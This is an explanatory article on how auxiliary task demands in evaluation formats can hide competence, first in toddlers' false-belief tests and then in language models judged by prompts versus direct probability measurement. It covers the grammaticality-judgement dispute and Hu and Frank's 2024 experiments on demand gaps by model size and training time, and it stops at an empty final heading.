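# Auxiliary task demands: how evaluation formats can hide a language model's competence

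## What a task demand is

A task demand, also called an auxiliary demand, is a requirement of a test that is separate from the ability the tester wants to measure. For example, a student who knows the history covered by a written exam can still fail by misreading the questions or writing too slowly to finish. Developmental psychologists have argued about such demands for decades, because young children often fail tests of abilities that they may already have. Researchers who test language models now have much the same argument. Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea from research on children to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

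### Children and false beliefs

The best-known case is the false-belief task. A child watches a story acted out with props. Sally hides a marble in one of two containers and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to the other one. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the original container, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the marble. Most children answer correctly from about age four. Younger children point to where the marble really is more often than they would by guessing.

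A three-year-old who fails a false-belief test may not yet understand that a person can believe something false, or may understand it but be unable to give the right answer. The test also requires the child to interpret a question, hold it in mind, choose a response and suppress the urge to point to where the object really is. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) lowered two of these demands at once in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task…*. In their picture-book story, Emma leaves an apple in a container, and her brother takes it away while she is out. The child never learns where he took it, which weakens the urge to point to its real location. During the story, the experimenter also asked two easy practice questions, such as "Where is Emma's apple?" with an apple and a banana to choose from. These got the child used to answering a "where" question by pointing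 to one of two pictures. On the test question, 25 of 32 toddlers (78%) pointed to the container where Emma had left her apple.

Toddlers did worse on two variants of the task. When each practice page showed a single picture, so the child did not practise choosing, 19 of 32 passed (59%), which is consistent with guessing, though the older half of the group, at around 33 months, still succeeded. When the practice was unchanged but the brother moved the apple to the other container, so the child knew where it was, only 7 of 32 passed (22%). Toddlers of roughly the same age therefore scored above chance, at chance or below it, depending on features of the test that have no obvious connection with understanding beliefs. These figures describe only cooperative toddlers, because Setoh and colleagues kept 144 and excluded 24 who would not point.

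A second laboratory has replicated the result. Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age*, found that 72% of 75 German children passed at 33 months. Some of these children had also taken part in an earlier replication by the same group, so the two replications are not independent. The children who passed were also more likely to pass a different false-belief test, about the unexpected contents of a sweet tube, 19 months later. But early success did not significantly predict performance on a later test about an object's location, on which children with better self-control did better.

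The meaning of the toddlers' success is more contested. Critics have suggested that the child points to the last place the apple was, or follows an association between Emma, her apple and a container, without considering what Emma believes. Setoh's group replied that a child using such a shortcut should rely on it more when the test is demanding, yet toddlers who had only one practice question did no better than guessing. This reply is reasonable but not decisive. Removing the question also doesn't always reveal the ability. *False belief attribution in toddlers* (Grazzani, Conte and Datteri, 2026) measured only where 50 toddlers aged 20 to 24 months looked, and found no sign of false-belief understanding.

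### Do easier versions help younger children more?

If young and older children share an ability and a task demand hides it in the young, removing the demand should help the young most, because the older children were already coping with it. The age difference should therefore shrink. Higher scores alone are not enough to show that a demand was hiding an ability, because an experimenter can make almost any test easier, and older children may benefit too. If everyone gains equally, the age difference remains and still needs explaining, perhaps by a difference in the ability itself.

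Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, looked for this pattern in the false-belief literature up to January 1998, 591 test conditions in all, and did not find it. Four changes to the task raised scores:

- telling the child that the move was a trick on the character
- letting the child help to make the move
- stating or picturing what the character believes
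- taking the object away altogether, so that it was in neither place

Each of these roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer at every age. A fifth change put a time marker in the question ("When Maxi comes back, where will he look first?"). It helped only the older children, the opposite of what the demand explanation predicts. Even with the most helpful features combined, a statistical model predicted that the youngest children would do no better than chance. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief itself changes during the preschool years.

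"Alike" here means alike in odds, so the same effect can differ in percentage points depending on where a group starts. They estimate that taking the object away multiplies the odds of success by 2.17. That lifts a group from 50% correct to 68%, but it would lift a group at 20% only to about 35%.

Later experiments have weakened the 2001 conclusion. Wellman and colleagues had no measure of practice in answering, which the toddlers in the Emma study turned out to need. With that practice, the toddlers scored above chance, as Wellman and colleagues had required of the demand explanation. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, then reported the missing age pattern in 230 children aged three to six. Their version had four boxes. In half the trials the experimenter told the child which box the object had gone to, and in the other half only that someone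 had moved it. Three-year-olds did significantly better when they did not know the new location, and were then as accurate as five- and six-year-olds. But they could have used a shortcut in those trials. The original box was the only one they could connect with the object, so they could point to it without considering anyone's beliefs.

So the question about children is still open, but the structure of the argument is clear enough to apply to language models. Hu and Frank built their experiments around it, using smaller and less trained models in place of younger children.

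### Construct, competence and performance

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the underlying ability that a test is supposed to measure. Testers can't observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from scores.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" so that the distinction applies to a machine without assuming that it knows things as a person does. A system can perform well without competence, like a student who cheats, or perform badly despite having it, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models are alert to the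 first possibility but almost never consider the second.

A task demand is also different from difficulty. In Hu and Frank's example of an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, and arithmetic is the construct. Turning the sums into word problems leaves the arithmetic unchanged but adds a demand, because the pupil now has to read a story and extract the numbers. When an evaluation has fewer demands, the score depends more on the construct and less on everything else, but the evaluation isn't necessarily more lenient. A change in demands can even raise scores, for instance when a word problem involves something familiar.

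Hu and Frank acknowledge that psychology has no precise definition of a task demand. This may be partly because what counts as a demand depends on what the tester wants to measure. In the arithmetic example, if the tester wants to know whether pupils can work out their change in a shop, then understanding the situation is part of the ability, and the word problem is the better test.

### How a language model assigns probabilities

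A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word from a fixed list). An evaluation can measure these probabilities. For example, after "Every child", a model that has learned English grammar will give "has" a higher probability than "have".

The probability of a whole string of words follows by multiplication. Each token contributes its probability given all the tokens before it:

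P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a string has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The string's probability is their product, 0.01. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers usually add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum here is −0.7 − 1.6 − 2.3 = −4.6, and a sum closer to zero means a more probable string. Since no token has a probability above 1, an extra token can never raise the product, so longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. Comparisons therefore work best between strings of about the same length. Where the possible answers differed in length, Hu and Frank averaged the log probabilities over tokens instead of summing them.

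The model produces these probabilities whether or not anyone asks it a question. To generate text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. A tester can therefore read the probabilities directly or have the model write an answer, and the two methods make different demands on the model.

The difference is likely to matter most for a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, without the further training to follow instructions that chatbots have had. A base model continues the text it is given, and one exam question can plausibly be followed by another instead of an answer. Responding with an answer is therefore a real requirement of the test for a base model, much as pointing to one of two pictures was for the toddlers.

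### When is a requirement auxiliary?

Every test requires something besides the construct it is meant to measure, but these extra requirements don't explain every failure. For Millière and Rathkopf, a requirement is a demand if it lowers performance, and the demand is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the construct. In their grammar example, a tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better English sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two. Models often do worse on the explicit question, so the question is a demand. The demand is auxiliary because a system could keep track of which verb form goes with which noun without being able to judge sentences.

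Whether a requirement lowers performance depends on who is taking the test. Pointing to one of two pictures is effortless for adults but apparently not for 30-month-olds. This complicates comparisons between people and machines. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people did better than language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The examples resemble the toddlers' practice questions, but they may also help with the skill being tested. Asking where Emma's ball is teaches a child nothing about false beliefs, whereas example sentences could teach a model some grammar along with the format.

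Task demands are one of three kinds of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary factors, meaning anything outside the competence that lowers performance. The second kind is a limit on how much computation a system can do before it answers, as when a student who can solve a problem on paper has to do it mentally. The third is interference from another process inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf's example comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that such a network could develop a general method for these sums while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results on new ones, until further training removed them. Rewording the test would not have prevented this interference, so a low-demand test can still underestimate a model.

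### The shuffled alphabet

The criterion is easier to apply to the grammar example than to a dispute over analogies, which Millière and Rathkopf also discuss. In one kind of analogy puzzle, A B C changes to A B E, and the solver has to change M N O in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is M N Q. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including this one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried a version with a shuffled alphabet, which the solver has to use in place of the usual one. The models' scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

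There is a good case for that reading. Someone who grasps the relation "two places further on" should be able to apply it to any sequence, so a model that succeeds only with the ordinary alphabet may be relying on letter sequences that appeared often in its training data.

Webb and colleagues answered in 2024 that the shuffled version requires the solver to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time could not do reliably without a tool for running code. On this view, the models failed at counting, and their scores are weak evidence about their capacity for analogy. Millière and Rathkopf tend to agree. They point out that people also have to keep track of steps but can look back at the shuffled alphabet, so the same requirement may be much easier for them to meet.

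The two sides disagree about a fact in the first part of the criterion, and experiments could settle it. One experiment could test counting alone by asking a model which letter comes two places after K in the shuffled order. If the model answers reliably but still fails the puzzles, counting doesn't explain the failures. Another could remove the need to count, by printing each letter's position beside it or by using puzzles whose rule involves no positions, such as deleting a repeated letter. If scores then return to the level of the ordinary alphabet, that would strongly support Webb's explanation. Wrong answers would also be useful evidence, since an answer one letter off suggests a miscount, while an answer that follows some other rule suggests that the model never found the relation. Letting the model run code is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program it writes might do some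 of the analogical work as well as the counting.

The second part is harder because it depends on the definition of analogical reasoning. If analogical reasoning means noticing that two changes are the same, then counting is independent of it. If it also includes applying a relation in an unfamiliar system, then working with an unfamiliar alphabet is arguably part of the ability, and a model that can't do so lacks some of what Lewis and Mitchell were testing for. Researchers can't settle the definition by experiment, so they would have to choose one before running the test.

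## Asking a model about language, or reading its probabilities

A tester can check whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar in two ways. In direct measurement, the tester reads the probabilities that the model assigns to words or sentences. With a metalinguistic prompt, the tester asks the model a question about a piece of language. The table shows both methods on two examples from Hu and Levy (2023), *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*.

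| | Direct measurement | Metalinguistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | Give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word | Quote the same words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer |
| Whole sentence | Compare the string probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Show both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the answer |

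Both methods compare two probabilities, but with the prompt, they are the probabilities of two answers to a question. To answer well, the model needs the agreement rule ("keys" takes "are", even with the singular "cabinet" in between), and it also has to understand the question, apply the rule to the quoted words and report the result. A model that did all this perfectly would give each verb the same probability after the question as after the phrase alone.

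"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in a single feature that makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They have the same length and share all but one word, so a difference in the probabilities a model assigns them should mostly reflect the verb form.

### Comparing the two methods

Hu and Levy tried both methods on six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, and three were OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family. Five of the six had received some training on instructions, so they were better prepared for questions than a base model would be. There were four tasks:

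- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview")
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better sentence in a minimal pair

For each task, Hu and Levy took a direct measurement and wrote three metalinguistic prompts: a simple question, an instruction addressed to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more words between the quoted text and the answer. None of the prompts included worked examples.

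Direct measurement was nearly always more accurate than asking the model. The exceptions were in the tasks about single words. The smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when it received the instruction, and the largest did relatively well with the longer question. Two of the OpenAI models also did relatively well with the longer question when they had to choose between two words.

The comparison was uneven for the task of judging a single sentence, because the direct score came from comparing both sentences of a minimal pair, while each prompt contained only one. The last task is fairer because its prompt contains both sentences. Prompted models did better on it than on single sentences, provided they were above chance, but direct measurement still scored higher.

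Hu and Levy also checked whether the methods agreed item by item. In the tasks with two options, they took the difference in log probability between the better and the worse option under each method, then correlated these differences across methods. Agreement generally weakened as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt became less like the bare text. We would expect this pattern if the question is itself a task demand. They concluded that failure on a metalinguistic prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a rule. Examples in the prompts might have narrowed the gap, but they did not test this.

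### Katzir's objection

That conclusion assumes that a model can have an ability it fails to show. The linguist Roni Katzir disagrees, arguing that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures reveal flaws in that competence. A person who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses can often work it out with more time. But a model computes its next-word probabilities in full every time, and Katzir holds that more time and resources would not help it.

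Hu and Levy propose instead that a model's competence lies in its string probabilities, and its performance in how it responds to prompts. They point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains examples, or when the models can write out their reasoning before answering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that extra resources don't help.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer. A model's reply to a question also comes from next-word probabilities computed by the same network, so why should the probability of "Every child has studied" count as competence and the probability of "Yes" as mere performance? As with the arithmetic word problems, the answer depends on what the tester wants to measure. A wrong "Yes" is a real failure if the tester wants to know whether the model can mark a pupil's grammar, but not if the test is meant to measure subject-verb agreement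 alone.

When a developer withholds a model's probabilities, testers can only ask the model about language. For example, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

### A dispute over 80 sentences

The two methods soon led to opposite conclusions about the same material. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) compiled 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight grammatical phenomena. They showed each sentence to three OpenAI models ten times and asked, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?"

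The models were right 57% of the time. They answered yes in 75% of cases, and the most biased, text-davinci-003, did so in 89%. They therefore accepted most of the grammatical sentences, but none beat chance on the ungrammatical ones. They also often changed their answer when asked the same question again. Eighty native speakers who judged the same sentences were far more accurate and more consistent than the models on the ungrammatical ones.

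A bias towards yes makes such scores hard to interpret. A model that always says yes gets every grammatical sentence right and every ungrammatical one wrong, whatever it has learned about grammar. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* reports that 16 open-weight models often showed a response bias on yes-no questions about world knowledge too.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-scored the material by measuring probabilities directly. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Scores were at or near 100% for every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People also had trouble with centre embedding, and were right only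 47% of the time. The probabilities also tracked how acceptable people found each sentence. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 for the two models.

Some of the original labels were also doubtful. Dentella's group had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted them.

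The original test had also differed slightly between people and models, because people pressed C for correct or N for not correct, whereas the models could answer freely. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the wording that people had seen, the yes bias disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Text-davinci-003 lost its bias but still scored near chance. It had done well on minimal pairs, so the question itself was probably the cause. The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants.

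Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al.*, objected that using minimal pairs held humans and models to different standards. The people in the original experiment had made absolute judgements of one sentence at a time, whereas minimal pairs test relative judgements between two sentences. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off and ungrammatical ones below it. They searched for the best possible cut-off in the probabilities that Hu's group had published. For the 13 models from Hu and Frank, it classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

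### Message and grammaticality

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, replied that a cut-off should be expected to work badly even in a model with good grammar. Their argument starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message in mind and puts it into words, usually grammatically but sometimes with an error. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message m that it might express, and over whether the writer expressed it grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

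P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

Here P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message, P(g | m) is the probability that they do so with or without an error, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they produce this string.

To simplify the sum, they assume each message has only one grammatical wording, and errors are rare and about equally likely for all messages. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then about (1 − ε) × P(m), and the probability of a sentence with one error is about (ε / K) × P(m).

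The two sentences in a minimal pair have the same likely message, so P(m) is the same for both and the grammatical sentence should be more probable. When two sentences are unrelated, the difference in P(m) can outweigh the penalty for an error. For example, if the penalty ε / K is one in ten thousand, an ungrammatical version of a message with a probability of one in a million has a probability of one in ten billion. That is still a hundred times more probable than a grammatical sentence whose message has a probability of one in a trillion.

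Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On Earth, a message about a single moon is much more likely than a message about several. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the grammatical strings higher probabilities on average. But it gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", so any probability cut-off for grammaticality must misclassify at least one of the two.

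GPT-2 may still have learned the agreement rule. "The moon emerge" most likely expresses the message that the one moon emerges, so it should be compared with "The moon emerges". Minimal pairs need care because sentences that differ by only one word can express different messages. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues themselves count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the example's seven minimal pairs.

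They tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two models for each language. Within minimal pairs, the probabilities of the two sentences were correlated, as they should be if a shared message largely determines both. This is weak support, because two sentences with almost the same words would have similar probabilities even in a model that had learned only how common each word is. In both languages, larger differences in probability also went with larger differences in how acceptable people found the two sentences, which is more informative. The theory also implies that this link should weaken as the pairs become less closely matched, but it did so only in English.

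The test of unpaired sentences used only English, with GPT-2 and Meta's open model Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues then pooled the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and measured how well the models' probabilities separated them. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no separation and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC never exceeded 0.75, even when they adjusted the probabilities for sentence length or for how common the words were.

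### Judging one sentence at a time

The lack of a good cut-off is therefore poor evidence that models haven't learned grammar. It isn't evidence that they have, either, since a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences badly. The evidence that they have learned it comes from the minimal pairs.

The critics' objection is partly right. People can usually say whether a sentence is well formed, however odd its message. A string's probability does not provide that judgement, because it reflects both the string's grammaticality and how likely its message is. In a test by Dentella and colleagues, three models did not judge sentences as people do. High scores on minimal pairs do not contradict that finding, but they do undermine the group's further claim that the models were not sensitive to the grammatical violations.

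Hu, Wilcox and colleagues respond that a fair test has to suit whoever takes it, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by its ability to solve a Rubik's cube. That is sensible for finding out what a model has learned. But it gives less support for calling the models' grammar "human-like", as the 2024 letter does, because the models' minimal-pair scores came from a different test from the one people took. GPT-4 did take the same test as people and scored higher, though the critics suggest that it may have seen the sentences online.

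The critics have continued to use prompts. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, questioned OpenAI's o3-mini-high about sentences built from "glart", an invented word that names some aliens and can also mean "to please". The model accepted a string with one "glarts" too many. When they asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a strange but grammatical one. The model did fail to judge grammar and to follow instructions about it, but the title's claim is about what the model represents, which answers to prompts can't establish.

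Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked inside the networks instead. As a model reads a sentence, it converts each token into a long list of numbers. Li and Kim took the list for the final punctuation mark, averaged these lists separately over many grammatical and many ungrammatical sentences, and subtracted the ungrammatical average from the grammatical one. The difference is a direction from the ungrammatical sentences towards the grammatical ones. This simple classifier, called a linear probe, counts a new sentence as grammatical if its list falls on the grammatical side, so it can judge a sentence without comparing it with another.

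They fitted the probe to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 other sets of sentences, each about a particular grammatical contrast. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels reliably and by at least five percentage points. Across 25 models, the share of sets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13% to 94%.

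The probe could have been detecting probability rather than grammaticality. To check, Li and Kim fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which should make a probe that relies on probability fail. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. In another experiment, probes detected a violation at the word that made a sentence ungrammatical, but not at the word before it. Plausibility had a small effect. Some probes fitted to English also worked in other languages, most consistently in the Llama models.

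Many models contain a rough dividing line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that string probabilities alone don't provide. Even in the five models with the strongest signal, successful English probes classified only about 67% of sentences correctly on average. Li and Kim used labeled sentences to find the line, and they have not shown that a model uses it when it writes or answers a question.

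Comparing the probabilities of minimal pairs was still more sensitive overall, especially in small models. But for some grammatical contrasts, the probe did better in nearly every model, even when both methods compared the same pairs. Grammatical information can therefore be present in a network without fully reaching its output probabilities. If so, direct measurement can also underestimate a model, and its competence should not be defined by string probabilities alone.

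## The 2024 experiments: do demands hurt smaller models more?

Hu and Levy found that models nearly always score lower on a metalinguistic prompt than under direct measurement. Hu and Frank asked whether this kind of gap is larger for weaker models than for stronger ones. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction, because the effect of the test method depends on how capable the model is. Wellman and colleagues had looked for the same pattern in children. Hu and Frank's prediction that weaker models would lose more could easily have failed. A demand might have lowered every model's score by about the same amount. Or the weakest models might have lacked the ability altogether and done equally badly on every version of a test, which would have made the gap smallest where Hu and Frank expected it to be largest.

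The researchers used a model's size and how long it had trained as rough measures of its capability. Size was counted in parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The researchers claim only that size and training might both help a model cope with demands, not that a small model resembles a young child.

### Four tasks in two versions

| Domain | Example item | Low-demand version | High-demand version |
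|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | A grid with its last cell missing: 5 9 3, 8 9 2, 1 9 7 / 8 4 7, 1 4 3, 5 4 2 / 1 2 2, 5 2 7, ? | Forced choice: compare the probabilities of the listed answers | Production: the model writes the answer |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. What does the coat cost? | Forced choice between the correct answer and the intuitive wrong one | Production |
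| Word prediction | A passage about breakfast that ends "It almost made up for the lack of", where the next word is "coffee" | Direct measurement of the last word's probability | The same word's probability after a question that quotes the passage |
| Grammaticality | "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | Compare the two string probabilities | Ask which sentence is more grammatical, and compare "1" and "2" as answers |

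In the grid, the middle digit stays the same along each row, while the order of the first and last digits changes from row to row, so the missing cell is 8 2 3. The coat in the price puzzle costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. Most of the sentence pairs came from BLiMP, a large public set of English minimal pairs.

It makes sense to call production more demanding for children, because infants of six to nine months look towards a named object well before they can say the word. This is less obvious for a language model, which is built to produce text. Hu and Frank argue that both versions draw on the same probabilities but that forced choice doesn't need them to be as precise. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, the wrong answer on the list 5%, and some irrelevant continuation 40%. The model passes the forced choice because it gives the right answer a higher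 probability than the wrong one. It fails production if the program writes out the most probable continuation, which is the irrelevant one.

Forced choice isn't always easier, though. Peter West and colleagues found that models were generally better at producing answers than at choosing them. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because some of the wrong options in that study were deliberately difficult.

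The 2024 experiments covered 13 open base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from five families: Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral. They also included ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, copies of the model saved at different points in its training, to study the effect of training time.

### Measuring the demand gap

The demand gap is the score on the low-demand version minus the score on the high-demand version. Hu and Frank did not subtract percentages. They first converted each accuracy p into log odds:

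log odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

demand gap = log odds(low-demand accuracy) − log odds(high-demand accuracy)

In an invented example, a small model gets 70% of items right in forced choice and 20% in production. Its odds of being right are 70 to 30 and 20 to 80, so its log odds are 0.85 and −1.39, and its demand gap is about 2.2. A larger model that gets 85% and 65% has a smaller gap, about 1.1, as the hypothesis predicts.

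In that example the gap also shrinks in percentage points, from 50 to 20, but the two scales don't always agree. Suppose a small model scores 60% and 40%, and a large one scores 98% and 90%. The gap falls from 20 points to 8, but in log odds it rises from 0.81 to 1.69, because going from 90% to 98% removes four out of five errors, while going from 40% to 60% removes only one in three. Log odds also stretch differences near zero, so a very low production score can make a gap look very large. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that a gap shrinks is safest when it holds on both.

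For word prediction, Hu and Frank did not score answers as right or wrong. Instead, they measured the gap as the difference between the last word's log probability under direct measurement and its log probability after the question.

### Results

| Domain | Does the gap depend on size? | Does it depend on training time? |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Yes (z = 2.63, p = .009) | Yes (z = 2.64, p = .008) |
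| Reflective reasoning | Not significantly | Not tested |
| Word prediction | Yes (t = 7.65, p = .005) | Yes (t = 24.41, p < .0001) |
| Grammaticality | Yes (z = 2.00, p = .046) | Not tested |

Each p-value is the probability of finding an interaction at least this strong if the gap did not really depend on size or training. The gap tended to shrink with size in all four domains, and the trend was statistically significant in three. Of these three results, the one for grammaticality is the least certain, because it only just passes the usual threshold of .05, and a common correction for running four tests would lower that threshold to .0125.

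Pythia mostly did not fit the pattern. Its gaps stayed roughly flat between 1 and 12 billion parameters, except in word prediction. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia trained on less data, 207 billion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for OLMo, Gemma and Llama-2. OLMo's gap was also fairly flat on grammaticality. They tested only one size of Mistral, so the evidence that the grammaticality gap shrinks as models grow within a family comes from five Gemma and Llama-2 models. The larger Gemma also trained on three times as much text as the smaller one, so size was not the only difference between them.

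Larger models did not generally do better at reflective reasoning. They strongly favoured the intuitive wrong answer. Small models slightly favoured the correct answer over the intuitive one, but they gave far more probability to odd answers that were neither correct nor intuitive. A small model could therefore pass some of the forced choices without being able to solve the puzzles, so its large gap doesn't show a hidden talent for reflection.

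Hu and Frank ran the training-time tests in only two domains, because even the finished OLMo 7B did poorly on the high-demand versions of the other two. In both domains the low-demand score was higher early in training. For word prediction, the direct score quickly levelled off at a high value, while the score with the question kept climbing. OLMo was good at predicting the words before it was good at giving them in reply to a question. This is a single training run, but it has the advantage of keeping the model's design and size fixed.

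### The guessing problem

Part of the gap between forced choice and production may come from guessing rather than task demands. A model that knows nothing gets half of its two-way choices right by guessing, but it almost never writes the right answer by luck. If it does so 1% of the time, its log odds are 0 for forced choice and −4.6 for production, a demand gap of 4.6. That is twice the gap of the small model in the invented example, which did know something.

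The gap will also shrink as models improve, even if production adds no demand. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, gives those correctly in both versions, and otherwise guesses. Its production score is k, ignoring lucky hits. With n options to choose from, its forced-choice score is k + (1 − k)/n. In log odds, the difference comes to:

gap = ln(1 + 1 / ((n − 1) × k))

The gap shrinks as k grows. With eight options, a model that knows 5% of the answers has a gap of 1.35, and one that knows 60% has a gap of 0.21. Hu and Frank predicted this pattern, and here guessing alone produces it.

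This arithmetic doesn't establish that guessing produced their results, but the statistical model behind the significance tests has no term for guessing, so it can't rule this out. Guessing could affect the reflective reasoning results most, because that task has only two options. It could affect the analogy results less. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) created the digit grids in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* and gave each one eight possible answers, so guessing yields 12.5%. If a small model scored well above 12.5% in forced choice and near zero in production, those scores would be good evidence of an ability that production hides, but the size of the gap alone would not be.

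The comparison between prompts and direct measurement avoids this problem. Both versions of the grammaticality task are two-way choices, so a model with no grammatical competence scores 50% on each and shows no gap. In word prediction, both versions measure the probability of the same word, and there is no list to guess from. Word prediction therefore supports the hypothesis most strongly, with significant results for both model size and training time.

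### One prompt and an informal definition

Hu and Frank used a single metalinguistic prompt for each task. They point out that Hu and Levy had found similar results with several prompts, but Hu and Levy did not test how the gap changes with model size. The form of the question can affect scores considerably. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) tried two kinds of question on BLiMP. One asked the model to choose between sentences A and B. The other asked about each sentence separately, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes". Of the base models, Llama-3 scored 77% when choosing between sentences and 74% when asked about them separately, while Qwen2 scored 81% and 89%. A different question could therefore have changed the size of a gap in Hu and Frank's results, and perhaps the order of the models.

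Another difficulty is that the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance on the grammaticality prompt at every size. A model scores 50% whether it doesn't understand the question or understands it but can't compare the quoted sentences. Hu and Frank think the gap might start to shrink in larger versions of these models, which is possible, but their data can't show it.

Task demand has no precise definition, so Hu and Frank had to rely on their own judgement. They classed a version of a test as low-demand if it resembled the model's training task or narrowed down the possible answers. Both criteria are sensible, but without an independent measure of demand, a tester could be tempted to label whichever version gets the lower score as the more demanding one.

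Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for such a measure inside the network. A Transformer, the standard design for language models, processes its input in a stack of layers. They converted the network's state after each layer into next-token probabilities, as if the network ended there, and compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one. Some items in a test on capital cities had a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for the capital of Illinois. On these items, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B gave the wrong city a higher probability in its middle layers and the right city a higher probability only later. The much larger Llama-3.1 405B gave the right city a higher probability throughout.

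Adding measures of this kind, such as the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, to the final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. The three researchers propose them as candidate measures of "load" in a model. They have not applied them to the contrasts of the 2024 experiments, where one would expect a heavier load in the high-demand versions. Even if they did, a late decision would show only that an item is hard for the model, and someone would still have to judge whether the difficulty is auxiliary. In the Illinois example it isn't, because knowing that Chicago is not the capital is part of what the test measures.

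### When asking works better

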